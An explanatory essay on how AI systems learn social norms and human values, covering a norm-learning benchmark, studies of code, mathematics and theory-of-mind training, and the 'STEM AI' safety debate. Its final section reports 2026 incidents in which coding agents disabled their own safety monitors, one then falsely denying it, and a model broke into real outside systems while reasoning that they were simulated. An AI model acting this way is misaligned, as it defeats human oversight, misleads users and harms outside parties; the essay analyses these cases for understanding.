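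### Ruling out norms one exit at a time

Nine of the 50 norms concern which door agents leave by. If the newcomer knows that one of these nine applies, watching three agents leave can be enough to identify it. For example, an agent in orange leaves by the left door and nothing happens. An agent in blue leaves by the bottom door and gets a red cross. An agent in green leaves by the right door and nothing happens.

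| Possible norm | Orange, left door, no cross | Blue, bottom door, cross | Green, right door, no cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves by the left door | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| Everyone leaves by the bottom door | Ruled out | | |
| Everyone leaves by the right door | Ruled out | | |
| Nobody leaves by the left door | Ruled out | | |
| Nobody leaves by the bottom door | Fits | Fits | Fits |
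| Nobody leaves by the right door | Fits | Ruled out | |
| Orange left, green bottom, blue right | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| Orange bottom, green right, blue left | Ruled out | | |
| Orange right, green left, blue bottom | Ruled out | | |

Only the ban on the bottom door fits all three exits, and the newcomer has worked this out without breaking any norm itself. Most of the evidence came from exits that drew no reaction. The orange agent's exit ruled out five norms, while the red cross ruled out only one more. If the newcomer had seen only the cross, five possible norms would remain.

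The elimination is this clean because every breach in NormGym draws a sanction. Where people let some breaches pass, the newcomer needs probabilities. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, start with a list of possible norms and update the probability of each one with Bayes' rule:

P(norm | events) ∝ P(events | norm) × P(norm)

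If the café overlooks half of all breaches, an exit without a cross only halves the weight of the norms that forbid it, instead of ruling them out. With all nine norms equally likely at the start, the same three exits leave the ban on the bottom door at 33% and four other norms at 17% each.

The learners that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built infer norms from agents acting against their own interests, without ever observing a sanction. They assume that everyone pursues their own goals within a shared set of norms. In the model, the probability that an agent takes an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value to that agent. Suppose an agent in the café passes the bottom door and leaves by another one ten steps further on, and each step lowers the value by 0.1 points. With no norm, it would choose the further door with a probability of only 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. If a ban took 20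 points off the value of using the nearer door, it would choose the further one almost every time. One such detour therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 3.7, and two multiply them by about 14.

The learner here needs to know what the agents want in order to work out the custom. This is the reverse of the cake example, where the host needed to know the custom to work out what the guest wanted.

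Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated world where agents gather apples beside a river that gets dirty. A learner considered 68 possible norms as it watched three experienced agents follow five of them, including one that required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, while trial-and-error methods need millions. It had trouble with a norm that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such norm existed.

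The learner also accepted far too many norms. By the end it had found 83% of the real ones, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, the river never got more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was that dirty, and it inferred that moving then was forbidden. Part of the problem was that the calculation took a shortcut by updating each norm separately, which counted the same evidence in favour of several overlapping norms. But a learner that sees only behaviour will always find it hard to tell a norm from a habit or a coincidence, and sanctions can help it tell them apart. This learner also had a complete list of possible norms, whereas a language model in NormGym has to think of them itself.

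### How well the models did

| | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88% | 88% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

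The 88% for people is based on the best result for each norm, not the average, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm. The best of four results can be high even if most people fail. If everyone had a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of the four would master it 88% of the time. People's real average may be much higher than 41%, but these figures don't show that people are better than Claude Opus 5 at learning the norms.

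Li and colleagues also trained a separate simple neural network for each norm. None of the networks had ever seen any text, and each trained for a million steps. Without penalties, the networks reached nearly every goal in the café. With penalties, joint success was only 8% for one network design and 13% for another. The networks spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited. They had apparently learned that moving was risky, but not which moves led to a sanction.

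Claude Opus 5 did far better with 200 steps of experience than these networks did with 5,000 times as many. This suggests that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but it doesn't suggest that social knowledge in particular made the difference. Claude Opus 5 is also much better at reasoning about grids and rules, and the small open-weight models failed even though they were trained on plenty of text about people.

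### Learning from one's own mistakes and from others'

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how close each written guess was to the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the sanctions continued. Guesses improved most after a model's own breach, less after another agent's breach, and hardly at all after other agents behaved acceptably.

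In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. It kept this guess from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, and revised it only when it got a red cross itself. People who took the test reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

This may be partly due to how the models received the evidence. Their written record listed their own recent sanctions, including up to five older ones, but not anyone else's. Another agent's red cross appeared only in the picture, for a single step, so a model that overlooked it couldn't find it later. The absence of these crosses from the record can't explain why the 173 moves made no difference, because those moves drew no crosses and the record included the other agents' recent positions.

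Training helped a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families. Joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes) when the model was trained both to choose acceptable moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. It reached 2.0% with training only on choosing moves and stayed at 0% with training only on judging them.

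The combined training raised the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves in the exercises from 53%, close to chance, to 84%. Yet in the café scenario, the model still hardly revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might gain more, but practice at spotting breaches evidently isn't enough on its own to teach a model to discover norms.

### Why one study found more copying

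Li and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant habits would mislead a model, and found much less of a problem than Wynn and colleagues did. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents a harmless habit, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each banned a door. In one of these, it took the other agents' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban on the bottom door.

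The studies disagree less than these results suggest, because they measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit. Joint success in NormGym depends only on breaches and unfinished tasks, so a newcomer could copy the others' pauses and still get a perfect score.

Li and colleagues examined the models' final guesses across all 50 norms and found many unnecessary rules. In Claude Opus 5's guesses, 43% of the rules were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. For one norm about queueing, the model described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep clear.

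Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the models. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models that ran the normative modules, and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered, where a stray habit is least likely to confuse it. The sanctions also differed. A red cross follows a single move, while a refusal to share reasoning follows a whole message, any part of which could have prompted it.

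The Direct Edit module had instructions to make messages consistent with the patterns in the members' conversations, so copying a star followed its instructions. The other three modules had instructions to find the rule, but they also copied habits. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate with the same habits would help show how much of the copying is due to weaker models.

### From a red cross to a cold silence

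Both communities are much more orderly than a family. Scripts control the other agents in the café, and the debaters have instructions to enforce a norm. The norm stays the same throughout, and the reaction to a breach is immediate. A family has many norms at once, and its members may disagree about some of them or change their minds.

In the café experiment, overlooking half of all breaches was enough to reduce certainty about the norm to 33%, even though each red cross still appeared at the moment of the breach. A household robot might also have to learn from delayed reactions. If it moved the dead man's chair on Monday, the widow might say nothing, as people in many countries think best, and her daughter might complain about it to her brother on the phone on Thursday. The robot would then have to connect the daughter's coldness on Friday with moving the chair on Monday.

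On the other hand, the robot would have background knowledge to help it, which these experiments deliberately take away. A rule about a dead man's chair is less arbitrary than a rule about queuing in a zigzag, so a robot that knew something about grief could suspect that the chair mattered before anyone reacted, and ask.

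## What is missing when training covers only formal domains

Training in "mathematics and code", which people sometimes blame for an AI system's ignorance of things like grief, can mean very different things. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind built to master chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, was trained on no human writing. A language model pretrained on a lot of code is also trained on billions of words of ordinary English. A language model trained on mathematics after pretraining starts with everything it learned from novels and advice columns, and may or may not retain it.

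### A system that has never met human text

David Silver, a central figure in building AlphaZero, thinks that learning by trial and error can achieve much more. Fortune (2026) reported that he had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder, he considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin), an announcement by an investor in the company, describes the company's goal as a "superlearner" that gets all its knowledge from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation.

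Such a system might well rediscover the laws of physics, which are the same everywhere, but it couldn't rediscover the custom of covering mirrors in a house of mourning, because nothing about mirrors or death implies it. Huang and Lin suggest that a superlearner could also rediscover language, but an agent that invented a language still wouldn't know English. Whether it acquired any background knowledge would depend on whether its world included people.

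Suppose someone gave a system trained like AlphaZero a year of recordings from a care home and asked it to infer what the residents value. It would first need something for their values to be about. A simple value learner describes each situation s by a list of features, f₁ to fₙ, and looks for the weight w that a person gives to each one:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

If no feature corresponds to privacy, no choice of weights can represent a resident who cares about privacy. A neural network can learn new features from the recordings, but it will learn features that help it predict what happens next. It could predict very accurately when a bathroom door will close without representing why people close it.

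The system would also be poor at judging how likely people are to act as they do. A strong chess player who leaves a queen unprotected is often setting a trap, while a six-year-old who does so has usually made a mistake. A system that had only played against itself would have no experience of how six-year-olds play. It might conclude that a confused resident who pours her tea into the sugar bowl is doing it on purpose.

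A system trained only on formal domains also wouldn't know which needs come first. Care home residents use the same call button to have the television turned up and to report chest pain. In chess, everything serves one goal, so a program can learn from its results how many pawns a bishop is worth. Until a resident dies, recordings from a care home don't show how much more chest pain matters than the television volume.

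Permissions would be missing too. A chess move is legal or illegal, and nobody's consent changes that. In the care home, a daughter is allowed to read her mother's letters because her mother asked her to, and a nurse may walk into a bathroom where a visitor may not. The recordings show people doing these things but seldom show whether they had permission.

The rules of chess have no exceptions. A care home may require visitors to leave by eight, but its staff would be appalled if anyone enforced this rule against the family of a dying man. A system trained on games has followed rules without exception millions of times, and doing so was always correct.

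These gaps follow from how such a system learns, but nobody has measured them in a care home. They needn't be permanent, because residents and staff could correct the system's mistakes. This could take a very long time, though, since the text-free networks in the café learned very little about its norms from a million steps of practice.

### More code in pretraining

Developers train most language models on a mixture of text and code, and they can vary the proportions. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) did this in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, using small models with 374 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained each model in one series on 132 billion tokens (words or parts of words), replacing between 0% and 90% of the English with code. They trained each model in the other series on the same 132 billion tokens of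 English and added code, up to half of the total.

Models trained on more code got better at arithmetic and at turning sentences into logical formulas. They got worse at some questions about the world, such as how many legs horses have, and at working out what people imply. In one test item, one person asks "But aren't you afraid?" and another replies that sharks never attack anybody. The model has to recognise that this means no. A value learner needs this skill constantly, because people rarely state what they want in full.

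Scores on these tasks fell even when the amount of English in the training data stayed the same, so a reduction in English can't fully explain the drop. Petty and colleagues suspect that models become less likely to learn linguistic patterns when language makes up a smaller share of the data.

However, the researchers found these tasks by searching 204 for ones where scores fell as code increased, and a few would do so by chance. They also compared the trends across all tasks with trends in shuffled data. In the series with a fixed total, the tasks that gained most from code gained more than chance would explain (p = 0.006), but the losses in the tasks that lost most were not significant. The loss of world knowledge is more believable because Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found it independently, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

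All these models are tiny by current standards, and none had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Even the training data that was 90% code included about 13 billion tokens of English, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime. The code also contained programmers' comments, which are ordinary language. So the experiment measures the effect of reducing the share of human text, a much milder change than removing it.

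### Further training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how training a model only on mathematics affects its other abilities. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, on the same problems by different methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, in this case correct ones written by a larger model. The other was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own solutions.

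| Score, % | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on long reasoning | Fine-tuning on short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Recognising made-up answers | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
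| Average of the four non-mathematical tests | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

Mathematical training therefore doesn't have to damage a model's other abilities. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics the most and didn't lower scores on any of these four tests, while fine-tuning lowered all four. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared more than 20 existing models, although those models also differed in other ways.

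Reinforcement learning may change a model less than fine-tuning on long reasoning does, because it works with answers the model already tends to give. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed how often the model used words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So". Fine-tuning on long reasoning also changed the use of many words unrelated to the task.

Scores of 1.7% and 2.3% are so low that the fine-tuned models were probably often answering in a form the test couldn't accept. That is easier to repair than lost knowledge, so "forgetting", the word researchers use for such losses, may be too strong here. The gain from reinforcement learning should also be discounted somewhat, because more than half of it came from the conversation test, where the original model had scored only 10%.

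The test of common sense about time is the closest of the four to background knowledge, since it covers facts such as how long everyday activities usually take. Scores on it rose by 6 points with reinforcement learning and fell by 30 with fine-tuning on long reasoning. No test in the study covers norms or needs, so a model could have kept its common sense about time and lost its knowledge of good manners without the study detecting it.

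### Long reasoning about other people's minds

Models trained on mathematics and code with reinforcement learning usually learn to reason at length before they answer. This might also help them work out what other people believe and want. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing nine models on three tests of theory of mind. HiToM uses stories in which people move objects, leave rooms and sometimes lie. Its questions can be as convoluted as where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

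| Correct answers, %: without / with long reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 60.7 / 54.7 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 79.7 / 80.3 |
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |

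In every pair, the model using long reasoning scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed. Qwen3 provides the fairest comparison because the same network was tested with reasoning switched off and on. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning doesn't fully carry over to theory of mind.

They also found that models made most of their HiToM errors in long answers, which they interpret as a sign that too much deliberation hurts performance. But the researchers stopped answers at 2,048 tokens wherever they could set a limit. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so many of them may have been unfinished. When the researchers instead interrupted Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one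 would expect if the limit had been cutting off its answers.

The ToMATO results are harder to explain this way, because length and error were less closely connected on that test. But most of the gaps there are under four points, and o3 was only half a point behind GPT-4o. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. For models of that generation, long reasoning was at best an unreliable help in understanding people.

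### Training on theory of mind itself

Training with verifiable rewards doesn't have to use mathematics. For example, a program can check a model's answer about where Ben will look for his keys if Anna moves them while he is out.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on seven combinations of three collections of theory-of-mind questions: HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Training on HiToM raised the model's accuracy on new HiToM questions from 44% to 83%. But on OpenToM, which was not used in training, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model.

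One result suggested what had gone wrong. After training on HiToM, the model answered only 73% of the simplest questions correctly but 94% of the most deeply nested ones, which were deeper than any it had practised. Before training, it had done much better on the simple ones.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the explanation in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. In HiToM, the right answer is nearly always where the object was when one particular character left the room. A program that applies this rule and ignores everyone's beliefs gets 95% of the questions right. The researchers checked eight collections and found shortcuts in four of them, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training.

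They then trained the same small model on collections without known shortcuts, and the results were much better. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised its accuracy on OpenToM from 46% to 89%, compared with 83% for supervised fine-tuning and 79% for reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When they changed a detail to flip the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike", accuracy fell by 8 points for the model trained by reinforcement learning with reasoning and by 17 for the fine-tuned model.

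Some of the skill also transferred. After training on OpenToM alone, the model improved from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. The ToMATO gain, though smaller, is better evidence of transfer because ExploreToM is one of the collections with shortcuts. So the 2025 failure was probably due in large part to the training questions, and the 2026 success shows fairly modest transfer.

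Neither study tests background knowledge. Working out where Ben will look for his keys takes no knowledge of whether Anna should have moved them.

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, looked for transfer in the opposite direction, from social practice to mathematics. They had copies of a small model play murder-mystery games, in which the characters question one another and then vote on who did it. Training rewarded every move by a winner and penalized every move by a loser, with adjustments so that roles that win more easily didn't dominate. Afterwards the model typically scored 2.5 to 3.3 points higher on tests of mathematics and following instructions, and more complicated stories helped more.

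Long calculations may well exercise some of the same skills as keeping track of who knows what, and when, but the result doesn't imply that they teach a model about people. A mathematics problem gives a model practice only in logic, while a murder mystery also gives it practice in social life.

### An experiment that would answer the question

All this evidence is very indirect, because none of these studies trains a system on formal data alone and then has it learn people's values. The language models had all read a great deal of human text, and none was tested on inferring what somebody values. The text-free networks in the café come closer, but they practised in the café itself instead of on mathematics. The claim that a system trained only on formal data would be bad at learning values therefore rests on arguments like the ones about the care home.

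A direct test could start with two models of the same size, trained from scratch with the same amount of computing. One would learn only from proofs, game records, and code with the comments and meaningful names removed. The other would learn from ordinary human text. Since the first model wouldn't know English, both would then learn a few hundred English words from neutral sentences such as "the cup is on the table". This course would have to be short because even neutral sentences contain some information about how people live.

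Both models would then read diaries of real people's choices and predict which of two outcomes each person would prefer after thinking it over. Researchers would get the right answers by interviewing the diarists, since a model can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about values. They would mainly compare how many diary entries each model needed to reach, say, 80% accuracy. Some diaries should include misleading behaviour, such as politely refusing cake or skipping medicine that costs too much.

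If the model trained on human text did better, it might just be a better learner in general. To check, the researchers could repeat the test with every noun and verb replaced by an invented word, which would make knowledge about cake and medicine useless. If the advantage disappeared, it came from that knowledge. They could also train a third model on text with hardly any people in it, such as geology books and repair manuals, to separate knowledge of people from familiarity with English.

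People could easily correct the formally trained model's ignorance if it needed only a few more diary entries. But if it still misjudged the polite guest after thousands of entries, it would be unsafe to rely on in anyone's home, however good it was at mathematics.

### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that ignorance of people could make an AI system safer. A human model, in their sense, is any model of people's preferences, approval or thinking, including the kind a value learner builds. They wanted researchers to put more effort into safe systems that don't use human models.

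Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for leaving knowledge of people out of an AI system is that people could then check its work independently. Suppose a system designs the public transport for a new city and people review the design. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the system has fitted it to their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the student's marks a less reliable measure of how well they know it.

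Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82

Now suppose the system has learned the reviewers' tastes, so that they approve 80% of its bad designs. The probability falls to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53

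This is barely better than skipping the review. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that no check is perfectly independent, because engineers who keep repairing a system until its designs look right may end up with one whose faults they can't see. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden faults to be weaker, because it acts only when the engineers intervene.

They also worry about manipulation. A system that wanted to hide what it was doing could do so much more easily if it knew what people tend to overlook. The murder-mystery training is a small example of how the abilities to understand and deceive people can improve together. Cai and colleagues found that the murderers' win rate rose from 59% to 71% when trained models played all the characters in the simpler stories. The training had also made the other characters much better at investigating.

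Ignorance of human values could also make the worst accidents milder. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a system's objective, a puzzle solver would merely avoid solving puzzles, but a system with an accurate model of human values would pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Even without a bug, a system that accurately represented and cared about people's values could be a target for blackmail, because others could threaten what it cared about.

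Two further concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that models people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, as people do. Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk from such parts is small.

Hubinger (2020) described a specific version of the idea, STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that examine its internal workings to make sure it wasn't representing anything else. Hubinger expects safety to be easier to achieve if the model doesn't represent people, partly because a model that represents agents is more likely to become one.

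He doesn't think ignorance would be enough. The most capable systems of this kind would probably still develop aims that conflicted with people's, since some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal. An engineering system could have a use for a city's electricity without knowing what a city is. A system that thought only about its assigned problems could also build a second system that thought about other things.

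### What would be lost

Kumar and Garrabrant discuss several objections themselves, starting with usefulness. Even if a system could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, it isn't obvious how anyone would use it to create a better future, because somebody would still have to decide what to prove or make. Hubinger is more hopeful about this, since solving problems such as protein folding could lead to cures without the system knowing anything about patients. His bigger concern is that STEM AI couldn't help align other AI systems with people, because that requires thinking about people. It might give the world powerful technology for building more AI systems without improving our understanding of how to make them safe.

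It would also be hard to keep information about people out of the training data. A city's public transport records would show one peak when people go to work and another when they come home. The standard height of a stair reflects the length of a human leg. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. A developer could reduce this information, but any description practical enough to be useful would contain some.

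In 2021 Scott Garrabrant discussed the problem with Rohin Shah, who had earlier led the experiments on learning people's biases (transcript in Bensinger, 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). Shah argued that systems can have more or less knowledge of people, and that how much they need depends mainly on their task. A physics system needs little knowledge of people, even if people provide the feedback in its training.

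Garrabrant pointed out that whether a system trained only on formal domains stays ignorant of people depends on the feedback it gets. If people judge only its results, such as whether it solved an equation correctly, it learns little about them. If they also judge its reasoning, it learns what they notice, like and miss. Developers have good reason to judge the reasoning, because a system can reach right answers through dangerous reasoning. Keeping a system ignorant of people therefore means giving up one way to check whether it is safe.

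Garrabrant and Shah disagree about how much that matters. Garrabrant is pessimistic about oversight. He thinks researchers might one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or people, but doubts they could tell whether a system that models people does so honestly or to manipulate them. Shah is more optimistic about oversight and wants more work on it, because he finds it much less likely that any plan could succeed with very little modelling of people. He still favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which seems sensible whichever of them is right.

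The hardest objection to STEM AI may be competition. Customers want help with letters, lessons and complaints, and a system that knows nothing about people can't provide it. Developers of STEM AI also couldn't build a strong mathematical model in the usual way, which starts with pretraining on human text. A reader of the transcript asked why companies would adopt safer methods instead of whatever works fastest and costs least. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant knew about these incentives and hadn't raised them because the two of them probably agreed on how strong the incentives were.

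Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether a system will model people, and then either do it very well or not at all. This is good advice, but it comes too late for today's language models, which have already been trained on what people write about themselves. Removing only some of that material would be risky. For example, a system trained on everything about persuasion but nothing about grief could talk a widow into selling her house without being able to predict why she might regret it.

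*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes removing an AI's goals instead of its background knowledge. The proposed "Scientist AI" would only estimate probabilities, with no freedom to choose what to output. It would still need to know a good deal about people, because people lie and make mistakes, and it has to separate the truth of a statement from the fact that somebody said it. If the design worked, it would address some of the same worries about manipulation by removing the motive to manipulate.

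### What such a system could be trusted to do

A system trained only on formal domains would be most trustworthy where people can state the whole task and check the result without relying on how convincing it looks. Mathematical proof is the clearest case, because a proof-checking program accepts or rejects each step regardless of how persuasive it is, although a person still has to check that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Protein structure prediction is also a good candidate, because a laboratory can compare the predicted structure with the real one.

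Designing a footbridge is a less suitable task for a system trained only on formal domains. Engineers can check whether the design will bear the load, but they can't check it against requirements that nobody wrote down. The cheapest design might have steps at both ends, which are difficult with a pram, and horizontal railings that a toddler can climb. An engineer who has used a pram and looked after a toddler might notice both problems. The system wouldn't, and it might seem competent enough that the engineer stops checking.

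In the mourning house, it could schedule the widow's heart tablets, but someone else would have to notice that she had stopped taking them.

Nobody could rely on a system that knew chemistry and nothing about people to refuse a request. Some medicines for Alzheimer's disease and some nerve agents block the same enzyme, and the system would treat a request for either as a problem about how a molecule binds to it. The system couldn't tell which customer to turn away, so whoever controlled access to it would have to screen the customers.

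## Incidents with deployed systems: not knowing a norm and not acting on it

A household robot that clears out a dead man's wardrobe may not know that families usually keep such things for a while. It may know this but not realise that anyone has died, or it may know both and clear the wardrobe anyway. Someone who could replay the day could tell these cases apart. If telling the robot about the custom stopped it, it had probably lacked the norm, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in the café once researchers told it the norm. If telling the robot about the death stopped it, it had misread the situation. If it was told both and carried on, the problem would be its goal.

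Replays of real incidents are rarely available. Of the companies and people behind the four 2026 cases described here, only Anthropic has published anything like one, and its results made it harder to tell whether the system didn't know the norm or knew it and didn't act on it.

### Driverless cars and a traffic break

Three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, saying they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended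 freeway rides in its other markets.

Neither Waymo nor the state gave a cause. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly from side to side across the lanes to keep traffic behind them, usually because of a hazard ahead. A driver who had never heard of the practice might see a slow car with empty road beside it and overtake. But software with a rule against passing a traffic break could make the same mistake if it failed to recognise one. Malle and colleagues had pointed out that a system can have the rule "if C then A" and still fail to recognise C. Nothing suggests that the car identified the traffic break and drove on regardless.

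Similar construction incidents had happened in May, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had to halt freeway rides in the state. The repetition is weak evidence against a missing rule being the cause, since engineers can add a rule quickly but need much longer to get the cars to recognise every possible arrangement of cones and lorries. Waymo's records could probably settle the question by showing how the cars classified the obstacles.

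### Agents that stretched an instruction

In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both were doing routine coding work. One had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and treated this as a reason to silence security alerts. The other removed a monitor so that a program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't.

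An employee whose boss asks her to look something up without posting in the office chat doesn't conclude that she should disconnect the fire alarm. Such limits on a request are a good example of the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described. Ignorance is a poor explanation here, because both agents considered whether the safeguards should stay before deciding that their instructions allowed otherwise. On a charitable reading, they knew that monitoring mattered but misjudged how far a permission extended.

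The false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because an agent that believed it had permission would have no reason to hide what it did. But the agent could have lost track of its own work and reported it wrongly, as language models sometimes do. AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

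If an agent simply reads instructions too broadly, it should do so on every subject, including file names and formatting, whereas an agent that tends to evade monitoring should do so mostly when the mistake leaves it less closely watched. OpenAI is developing tests for evasion, but to tell these two explanations apart, it would also need to count the cases where an agent read an instruction too broadly and monitoring wasn't involved. A few striking incidents don't show how common those cases are.

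### An exercise on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises wrongly, which gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

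If the model believed this, it had simply misread the situation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), leaned towards that explanation, but the September assessment withdrew it. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

In one of several tests of this explanation, staff had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1% during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but didn't do so when they interfered with its task.

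They also restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident after changing what it saw. At one of these points, with stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from taking the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to reach the same result in 22% of runs.

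Ignorance of the norm can't explain this, because early in the incident the model wrote that doing the same thing to the real service would not be okay. It then decided that the service was probably simulated. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing, and says the model was also reckless. So misreading a situation and pursuing the wrong thing are not always separate explanations. For example, a robot determined to finish tidying could keep finding reasons to believe that the husband was only on holiday.

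When staff inserted a reminder that only the named systems were part of the exercise, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The reminder was still in the model's context, but it had less influence once the model was busy with its task again.

The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do, since it went ahead much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

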